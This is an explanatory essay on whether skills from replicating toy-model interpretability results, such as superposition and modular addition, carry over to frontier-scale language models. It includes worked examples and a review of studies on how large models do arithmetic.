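# Whether skills learned by replicating toy-model results carry over to interpreting frontier-scale models

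## Toy models, large models and what it means for a skill to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, using its weights and internal activity. The weights are numbers set by training rather than by a programmer, so the people who build a network can usually say how they trained it but not how it works. Many researchers enter the field by replication, which means rebuilding a published experiment on a very small network and checking that the result appears again. Most of them hope to study the far larger language models that companies deploy. How much of what they learn on the small networks helps with the large ones is disputed, and probably differs from one skill to the next.

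*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts mechanistic work with behavioural study, which compares only a model's inputs and outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens mechanistic work to turning a compiled computer program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. Testing matters because networks often solve problems in ways nobody would guess. One small transformer learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2, by using a Fourier transform, a technique built on waves. Researchers understood the method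 only in retrospect.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head determines which earlier tokens to draw on and what information to copy from them. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that researchers can analyse these two operations separately.

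Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives at each token position, rather than replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling. This is convenient for interpretability because a researcher can split the total into the contributions of individual components. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The residual stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

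Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

### Features, circuits and the usual tools

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, often as a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. Many neurons, the individual units of the network, respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron doesn't always represent a single feature.

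One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, causing interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with a minimal network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then computes an estimate of the original list, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the features the network kept and how it arranged them depended on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. When features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as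 a pentagon.

A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example, the induction circuit, continues repeated text. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later repeats "Ada". One attention head stores at each position a record of the token before it. A second head in a later layer, the induction head, uses that record to find what followed "Ada" last time and raises the score of "Quill" as the next token. Induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

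Researchers study features and circuits with a few standard tools. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether it causes a difference in output. For example, a researcher might run a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, insert an activation from a sentence about the Colosseum, and see whether the predicted city changes from Paris to Rome. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from activations to change behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope of undoing superposition.

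### From artificial tasks to production models

| Kind of model | Example | Access for an outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an artificial task | The five-feature network; the modular-addition transformer | Can train it from scratch and inspect every weight |
| One- or two-layer language model | Attention-only transformers | Can train or download it and trace most paths from input to output |
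| GPT-2 Small | 12 layers, about 124 million parameters (weights) | Can run it in a free online notebook |
| Open-weight model with billions of parameters | Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 | Can download the weights; the larger ones need several processors |
| Production model | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Can usually only send text and read the reply |

Here, a toy model is a network small enough to study exhaustively. The first two rows fit this definition. GPT-2 Small does not, although it is small by current standards, because it learned from ordinary text and nobody has accounted for everything inside it. A frontier-scale model is roughly as large and capable as the strongest current systems, whether or not its weights are public. These models are now typically reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Many large models also differ from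 toys in design. For example, DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP in most layers with a choice among 256 smaller ones.

The literature uses "toy model" for quite different things. The "toy transformers" of the 2021 framework paper process real language but have no MLPs, while the models in the superposition paper process no language. A set of toy language models released for learners in 2022 had up to four layers, and a person who works on frontier models might well call GPT-2 Small a toy. The differences matter when somebody reports that toy work did or did not prepare them for large models, because the superposition paper's models are much less like a production model than GPT-2 Small is.

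### Why beginners start small

In 2022 the standard advice to newcomers was to start coding early, on small models, and to spend at least a third of their learning time doing it. A free notebook could handle models up to GPT-2 Medium, which has roughly 300 million parameters. Simple experiments took minutes, while much other machine-learning work took hours or days. Setting up the infrastructure became a serious burden once a model no longer fitted on a single GPU, and beginners were advised not to choose large models just because they seemed glamorous. One recommended route into research was to pick a paper, load its model, replicate its claims while reading, and then extend them. Much of this advice came from Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, who later changed it. His *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) recommends spending at most a month on the basics and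 suggests using larger open models after that.

Toy models also let researchers check their claims against a known answer. In the superposition toy, the researcher chooses the features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, where the amount of superposition can be measured exactly. In a real model, nobody knows the true list of features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests a new way of splitting up a network's weights on the same kind of toy, because the correct split, one simple matrix per input feature, is known in advance. Researchers also still study the toy for its own sake. Most recently, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature equal importance and examines when the network represents all of them and when it represents only some.

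Replicating a toy-model result lets learners check their work against a known answer. If they misread a plot or patch the wrong layer, their result differs from the published one, and they look for the mistake. On a large model, without a known answer to compare against, they could take the same mistake for a discovery.

### Findings and skills

The 2022 case for studying toy language models rested on two arguments. One was that circuits from small models recur in large ones, with induction heads as the main example. The other was that the work teaches people how to reverse engineer a model, including which ways of picturing it help, which tools work, and where they fail. The second argument came with a warning that some techniques that work well in toy models seem to carry over less well to large ones. People often conflate the argument about findings with the one about researchers' skills.

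On findings there is a growing literature. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies extending a claim about one model to another, and proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

- function: they do the same job;
- position: they sit at a similar depth;
- development: they appear at a similar point in training;
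- relation: they connect to other components in the same way;
- configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights.

Induction heads do well on all but the last, which makes them the most promising case for generalisation that Trott identifies. Their function also follows closely from next-token prediction, so it is unsurprising that many models develop them.

Trott tested position and development on an even simpler component, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The test used Pythia, a family of open models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random starting weights. Trott calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it, for every head at 16 points in training. In a sentence of n tokens this is R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), where A(i, i − 1) is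 the attention from token i to its predecessor and i runs from 2 to n. Such heads emerged at close to the same time in every size, around 1,000 training steps or some 2 billion tokens, though slightly earlier and more steeply in the larger models. Their location varied a good deal, even between versions of the same size. The study measured where heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions, and its largest model is far smaller than a frontier-scale one.

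Other work is more doubtful about generalisation. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their superposition results. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that frontier models differ so much in training data and architecture that each needs its own analysis. Trott considers a related objection, that automated tools might soon map every new model from scratch and leave little need to generalise. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the maps are alike.

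A skill can transfer to a new model even when the finding it produced does not. A student might learn that the previous-token head in one copy of the smallest Pythia model is in layer 3. That may be false of the next copy, but the procedure for finding the head, scoring every head by how much it attends one token back, works on any transformer whose attention patterns the student can read. Conversely, induction heads appear in models of many sizes, but a student who can find one in a two-layer model may have no idea how to explain a misleading answer that runs over several paragraphs. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for discovering circuits explain the choice of one token at a time, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. A newcomer can therefore use evidence like Trott's to predict what the next model will contain, but it is only indirect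 evidence of whether practice on the last one was useful.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, the use of a learned skill in a setting much like the one it was learned in, from far transfer, its use in a very different one. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) or at Chinese (far). They review a combined analysis of 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, of programmes such as working-memory exercises, video games, music and chess. The analysis found near transfer, but the far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations before corrections and zero once the analysis allowed for unpublished studies and compared trainees only with people who had done some other activity.

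This is a good reason not to expect toy models to make anyone a better thinker in general. It is a weaker reason to doubt that skills transfer from a two-layer transformer to a large one, since the two share a field and much of their machinery. Medical training may be a closer parallel. *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis of 59 randomised studies, found that skills learned on simulators generally transfer to other settings, and that simple equipment can be enough, especially for inexperienced trainees, although results varied widely between studies. However, medical simulators are built to resemble the job, while toy models were made by leaving out whatever made real networks hard to understand. Neither set of trials included interpretability researchers.

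The gap between working on toy models and working on frontier models also depends on the skill. Tracing a contribution through the residual stream is much the same in a model with two layers as in one with a hundred. But replication has no obvious equivalent of turning a vague worry about a deployed model into a question that an experiment can answer, because the question comes from the paper.

### What people disagree about

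Supporters of practicing on toy models argue that it builds lasting intuitions. Transformers of every size share the additive structure described above, and someone who has worked through it by hand in a tiny model no longer has to take it on trust. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) took a similar approach to research, starting with the simplest models in the hope of finding patterns that would apply to larger ones.

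A more reserved view is that toy models teach only the basics. After a few weeks the learner can write the code and run the standard techniques, and replicating another toy model adds little. Research taste, the judgement to pick good questions and drop bad ones, develops slowly and mostly through whole projects.

Critics go further, saying that toy models can teach misleading habits. A toy model can be explained completely, so learners may come to expect complete explanations. Barez and colleagues warn that in larger models, an intervention that works on one may fail on another, and an analysis may find one real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. A researcher who has learned to stop at the first clean result could miss those other pathways.

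Part of the disagreement is about what toy practice is being compared with. It is presumably better than no practice. It is much less clear that it is better than spending the same number of hours on an open-weight model with a few billion parameters, which gives messier results but is closer to the eventual work. The three views are also compatible if they describe different abilities, so it makes sense to consider the skills in four groups: concepts, meaning the ideas a researcher uses to picture a model; experiments on model internals; engineering, including problems that arise with large models but not in a small notebook; and research judgement, which covers choosing a question, doubting a result, and finding a proxy task, a measurable substitute for the real goal that shows whether the research is making progress.

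## What a toy-model replication trains, step by step

Many beginners rebuild the superposition network, the small transformer that does modular addition, or both. ARENA, a course in the technical skills of AI safety research, has exercises on each. The two projects differ a good deal in difficulty and in what the learner has to do.

### Building the superposition model

The learner starts by making data. Each input is a list of five numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. This step trains the most basic skill in replication, which is turning a paragraph of a paper into code and checking the output. For example, at 90% sparsity, about two of the twenty numbers in four inputs should be above zero.

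The model's two steps combine into a single line, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). W has two rows and five columns, so each column is an arrow in the plane, showing the direction the network uses for one feature. WᵀW is a five-by-five table of dot products, which measure how much each arrow overlaps with each of the others. Plotting both matrices trains a learner to read a matrix as geometry. The learner soon finds WᵀW more informative, because rotating all the arrows together changes W but not their overlaps.

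Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Elhage and colleagues use

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A common choice multiplies the importance by 0.7 from each feature to the next, so an error on the fifth feature costs about a quarter as much as the same error on the first. Two pressures then compete. The network lowers its loss by representing another feature, but if the new arrow overlaps with the old ones, each feature disturbs the others' outputs. In a purely linear network the disturbance always outweighs the benefit, and superposition never pays. The ReLU changes this because it sets negative disturbances to zero.

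### Five features in two dimensions, by hand

The pentagon is small enough to work out on paper. Each of five equally important features gets an arrow of length 1, with 72° between neighbours. Neighbouring arrows overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Arrows that aren't neighbours are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Without a bias, the network outputs 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for each of its two neighbours, and zero for the other two, since the ReLU removes the −0.809. The 0.309s are false alarms. To get rid of them, multiply WᵀW by a number s and add a bias b so that

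s + b = 1 and 0.309s + b = 0.

The solution is s ≈ 1.447 and b ≈ −0.447. The active feature now comes out at exactly 1 and the others at 0, so two dimensions represent five features without error.

This works for one active feature at full strength. With two, it fails, and the way it fails depends on which two:

| Active features, each at 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
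|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, they reinforce each other, and the network overstates both by 45%. Features 1 and 3 cancel each other out, and the network instead outputs feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive. The network also understates a weak feature on its own, returning 0.276 for an input of 0.5 and zero for anything below 0.309. Because real training data contain every value from 0 to 1, a trained network ends up with a smaller bias than this as a compromise.

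The table also shows why sparsity matters. At 90% sparsity, 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have exactly one, and only 8% have two or more, so the errors in the lower rows are rare. At 80%, 26% of inputs have two or more. If all the features are always active, the pentagon fails on every input, so the network keeps only two features.

Working through a case like this trains the learner to test a formula against numbers. The superposition paper gives the length of each arrow as 1/(1 − b), which would be 0.69 in this example. But recovering a single active feature requires the squared length to be 1 − b, or 1.447, so the arrows must be about 1.20 long. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) went back to toy models to study this kind of interference, because they consider it a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than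 on one example at a time.

### Training it, and knowing whether it worked

Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, doesn't always find the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn anyone reimplementing the model that two hidden dimensions are much harder to optimise than three. They trained each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. A learner who trains the model only once and gets a lopsided figure may waste hours looking for a bug. One learner who replicated every plot in their paper rewrote the training code a couple of times in the process.

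A mistake is harder to notice when the replication still produces the expected result. *Demonstrating Superposition* is a write-up by a learner who rebuilt the five-feature model in plain C, without a machine-learning library, and derived the gradient by hand. Ten thousand training batches took about ten seconds, and the pentagon appeared. But the gradient in the published code is incomplete. Every weight in W affects the hidden vector, which feeds all five outputs, so changing one weight changes all five errors. The code counts only the error in that weight's own feature. The arrows still spread out because an active feature pushes its neighbours away and every feature is active at some point.

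The missing terms may have affected the last run in the same write-up, which used 32 features. The arrows settled into a hexagon that included the eighth most important feature but not the sixth or seventh. The write-up's author concluded that the network had fallen into a local minimum, an arrangement that no small step improves. Yet Elhage and colleagues mention in a caption that their models don't arrange six independent features as a hexagon. Another learner, in *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, added features hoping to get a hexagon and still got a pentagon, with the extra features lying on top of the existing five directions. If the 32-feature run used the same code, the faulty gradient could have produced the hexagon. Checking against a known result catches only mistakes that change the result, but nudging one weight, measuring how the loss changes and comparing that with the calculated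 gradient would have exposed the error.

Later parts of the paper require a measure that still works when nobody can draw the arrows. For a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the arrow Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The top measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the bottom measures how many features share its direction. In the pentagon this gives 1/2.5 = 0.4, as it should when five features share two dimensions equally. Plotting Dᵢ for the larger model shows clusters at 1/2, 2/3, 2/5 and other fractions, each of which corresponds to a particular shape. A learner who reproduces this plot has practised replacing a picture with a statistic.

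Experienced researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI used the same model differently, reproducing the main results from a draft before publication, without the original code. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood also replaced the ReLU with other activation functions, which considerably changed the conditions under which superposition occurs. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, ignoring the bias, and found an arrangement the original authors had missed. Beginners can also extend the model, which is a different exercise from matching a published figure. Roe and Goldstein, a mentee and mentor from a research programme, spent roughly 30 hours on variants of the toy model for *alternative models of superposition*, and wrote that they weren't confident in the findings.

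### The modular-addition network

The other standard project is to explain how an already trained network works. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two whole numbers modulo 113. Their main network has a residual stream of 128 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. It reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and predicts the answer at the equals sign. The training set is 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs.

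The network memorises the training sums within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the data). It keeps failing on the sums held out of training until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them climbs to nearly 100%. This late jump, called grokking, depends on weight decay (a constant pressure towards smaller weights) or a similar constraint. Learners who train the network themselves have to get the settings right and then wait through thousands of epochs in which nothing seems to happen.

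The algorithm treats numbers as angles on a circle, at several speeds. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. For each k the network uses, it does the following:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
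3. The output weights compute, for every candidate answer c, cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the results for its different values of k, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

The main network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers. For example, 70 + 50 = 120, which is 7 modulo 113. At k = 14, the correct answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. At k = 35, 7 again scores 1, but 15 scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives 2 for 7 and about 0.01 for 15.

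Following the algorithm takes school trigonometry and some care. The first formula in the paper's step 2 has a misprint, cos(wa) instead of cos(wb), which anyone who tries it on two numbers will notice. The harder skill is connecting each line of the algorithm with particular weights and activations.

### How the replication tests the algorithm

After finding waves in the activations, Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on them. Reproducing those tests is probably the most valuable part of the exercise, though a learner could stop after finding the waves.

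The researchers first applied a Fourier transform to the embedding weights. Only six frequencies had substantial weight, and the later parts of the network use five of them. They then multiplied the two matrices that lead from the MLP to the output. If the algorithm is right, the product should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Those ten directions reproduced the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along each direction, the predicted function of a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the MLP's activity. A simple formula using a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well.

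The remaining tests were ablations, in which a researcher deletes or replaces part of a network and measures the effect. None of them used activation patching. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing everything from the output scores except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

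The learner also has to decide what counts as the same result. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies, so someone whose network settles on 17, 32, 42 and 51 has still replicated the paper. Changing the setup can make a bigger difference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms. In some of that work, simple networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113.

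Finally, the replicator learns to turn an explanation into a measurement. Nanda and colleagues define restricted loss as the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and excluded loss as the loss on the training data when only those five are removed. Tracking both measures through training shows that the network builds the algorithm between roughly epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while its test performance barely changes. Test performance improves suddenly afterwards, as weight decay removes the memorised answers.

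### Where learners get stuck

In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) describes replicating the paper with a fellow learner after most of the ARENA course, and calls it harder than the rest. The hardest idea was to view each neuron's values as a grid. Running all 12,769 sums through the network gives 12,769 values for each neuron. They show no obvious pattern in one long list, but they form regular waves in a 113-by-113 grid with a along one side and b along the other. Balcells also found it counterintuitive to plot one embedding dimension across all the numbers, having expected to plot all the dimensions of one number. Both difficulties concern how to slice a table so that its pattern becomes visible, and have little to do with programming.

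Averaging caused a subtler problem. Balcells first averaged attention over all the inputs and found that every head divided it equally between a and b, which seemed sensible because the order of addition doesn't matter. But the average hid how much attention varies between individual sums. It covers most of the range from 0 to 1, and in two of the heads this variation does some of the multiplication in step 2. Balcells's next plots kept the inputs separate and showed this variation as waves.

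In the reading notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, the writer got stuck on the two-dimensional Fourier transform until opening the original code, which builds the wave patterns explicitly instead of calling the standard function. The notes end with a doubt about whether the paper shows how the network combines a and b, or only that the sum is present by the end. The paper's appendix answers part of this with its analysis of the attention heads. The doubt was still reasonable, since *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies a simpler network without attention, begins with the question of how a trained network uses its Fourier features to carry out the addition precisely.

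A researcher can misinterpret an ablation even when the code runs correctly. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, a project for an AI safety course, trains a tiny transformer to reverse a list of digits and add 1 to each, modulo 4. Disabling the MLP cut accuracy from 100% to 17.67%, and disabling attention cut it to 29.19%. The author writes that losing attention did more damage, though accuracy fell further without the MLP, and suggests that a larger test set would have narrowed the gap. With 5,536 test sequences, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of more than 11 percentage points.

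The project also concludes that attention does the reversing and the MLP does the adding. But in its own printed results, the correct digit was already the leading candidate before the MLP contributed anything at two of the four positions shown. The task divides obviously into reversing and adding, so it was easy to find the same division in the network.

### Skills the two projects train

| Skill | Superposition model | Modular addition |
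|---|---|---|
| Turning a description into code | Data, model and loss from scratch | Less, if the learner loads a saved network, as Balcells did |
| Reading weights | Arrows and their overlaps | Products of several matrices, sorted by frequency |
| Training and debugging | Repeated runs, gradient checks | Weight decay and the amount of data, if training from scratch |
| Testing by intervention | Very little | Removing frequencies, neurons and directions |
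| Inventing a measure | Dimensionality | Restricted and excluded loss |

How much a learner practices depends on how much of the work the course has already done. One set of ARENA exercises, *intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab*, gives learners a lot of guidance in replicating a paper, and only one of its seven sections is open-ended. Learners practice much less when they fill in a missing function than when they decide which functions to write.

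### What neither exercise contains

The learner already knows that the network uses waves, so taking a Fourier transform is just a step to follow. The original researchers had to discover the pattern. Tom Lieberum noticed the unexpected periodicity in an early version of the network, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm. A replicator doesn't have to wonder whether there is a pattern, or spend a week on a transform that reveals nothing.

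In a replication, someone else has already chosen the question, and it has a neat solution. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, since not all of them have an algorithm that can be written down. The paper needed one measure to follow the learning of addition and another for multiplication. A learner choosing a task alone could easily have picked one of the harder operations.

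In the basic superposition model, the features are independent and the learner sets how often each one occurs. In modular addition, the learner can run every possible input and fill the whole 113-by-113 grid. Nobody can list every possible English paragraph, so a researcher working with text has to choose a sample, and a pattern in the results may come from the sample rather than the model.

Replicating these toy results gives no practice in working with a model too large for one device. The five-feature network has 15 parameters, ten in W and five in b, and the modular-addition transformer has fewer than 250,000. The transformer's MLP activations at the equals sign, for every possible sum, take up about 26 megabytes. The learner can save all the activations first and decide later which ones to look at.

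Nanda and colleagues note that a single circuit solves their task, whereas larger models use many bigger circuits. They also say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to this kind of network and task. The exercise comes closest to a mixture of mechanisms in the middle of training, when memorised answers and the general algorithm coexist. Excluded loss can separate the two only because the researchers had already identified the algorithm's frequencies in the finished network.

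## Concepts and intuitions: which ones hold in large models and which mislead

Someone who has finished the modular-addition project has learned in detail how a network adds by rotating points on circles. Language models also learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. Several groups have studied how they do it, so we can compare what a beginner would expect with what researchers found.

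A learner who took the toy at face value would probably predict that a large model

- represents numbers as waves;
- uses arbitrary frequencies, which differ from one model to the next;
- answers questions about months or weekdays with a circle of the matching size, as the toy does for 113;
- relies on one algorithm for nearly all of its performance.

The prediction about waves has held up well. The others have mostly failed.

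### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each one all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They then applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's residual stream across the numbers from 0 to 360, much as a replicator does with the toy's embedding, and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the activations also contained a roughly straight line from small to large. A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, so they proposed that the model builds its representation of a number a from nine quantities:

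a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They tested this with activation patching. They gave GPT-J a problem containing the wrong number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. The table compares the helix with the real activation and with a compression by principal component analysis (PCA), which assumes no particular shape. Each figure comes from the layer where the patch worked best.

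| Task | Real activation | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part only | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix reproduces 86% of the effect of the real activation. It does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation task, so the model probably uses some information about numbers in these tasks that the helix leaves out.

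*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the toy's circles with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths end to end. GPT-J's helix contains a circle and a line, but the line contributes little, since circles alone scored 6.83 on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest the line is too noisy for accurate sums.

The researchers conclude that all three models use a version of the toy model's algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate the operation that combines the two helices. The toy model combines them by multiplying sines and cosines. The evidence for the sum's helix was also weaker in Llama than in the other models.

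### Familiar waves with a different cause

The toy model was a good guide to the representation but not to its frequencies. Its k = 14 corresponds to a period of about 8.1, which has no significance outside arithmetic modulo 113, while the periods that recur in language models are 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found these periods in every pretrained model they examined, from older word embeddings to DeepSeek-V3. They also found them in a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text.

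A spike in a Fourier plot can mislead anyone who has learned to treat it as the sign of a modular algorithm. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that keeps a running memory as it reads, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger spike at period 10, but a linear probe for a number's last digit did no better than chance on it. On the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

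A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents each number from 0 to 99 by the sum of its digits. The sum rises by one from each number to the next, except at multiples of ten, where it drops, so a Fourier transform shows a clear period of 10. But 4, 13, 22, 31 and 40 are all represented by the value 4, so no probe can recover the last digit from it.

Fu and colleagues list the original modular-addition paper among those that inferred too much from a spectrum. That seems harsh, since Nanda and colleagues then deleted the frequencies and measured the effect on the model's performance. The criticism does apply to a learner who reproduces the plot of the waves but skips these ablations.

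### Counting months in base 10

Month arithmetic is a natural test of the toy model's main idea, that modular addition is rotation around a circle. Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months on a circle, so a researcher trained on toy models would expect a language model to find the month six months after August by moving halfway around it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested that expectation on Llama-3.1-8B and refuted it. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers copied part of an activation from the August question into an unrelated sum at layer 18, where the model combines its two inputs. The output changed to 14, or sometimes to 114. A circle with twelve positions can't distinguish 14 from 2, so the model can't have been using one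 at that point. Across all the month questions, such copying produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

The circle of months does exist, both at the word "August" and again for the answer in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. But its shape suggested an algorithm that the model doesn't use. When the model answered month questions wrongly, the copied activation still gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so the mistake often came in converting the sum back to a month.

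The addition mechanism looks similar to the toy model's. In the MLP at layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, that fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The model uses the same neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Someone who knew the toy model would recognise these neurons by their wave-like activations, but would probably have looked for a separate group with a period of 12.

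### Rules of thumb, and Claude's 36 + 59

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and described something much less like an algorithm. In Llama3-8B, a circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four basic operations. The circuit needed about 200 neurons per layer in the later MLPs. Many of these neurons implement a rule of thumb. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Given 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158. Other neurons with other rules do the same, and together they give 158 the highest score.

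Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind. Their criterion was fairly loose, because a neuron qualified if its top-activating inputs overlapped by more than 60% with those that fit a rule.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the two accounts as opposing camps, one arguing for algorithms and the other for heuristics. Part of the disagreement is about description, since a neuron that responds to every even total follows a rule of thumb, but its response is also a wave with period 2. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is harder to describe with a small set of waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the toy model's algorithm may be one of several methods working together.

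Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model in early 2025, also uses several methods at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it completes 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 that lead to a feature for a sum near 92. A second path works out the last digit, using a feature that maps numbers ending in 6 and 9 to a sum ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

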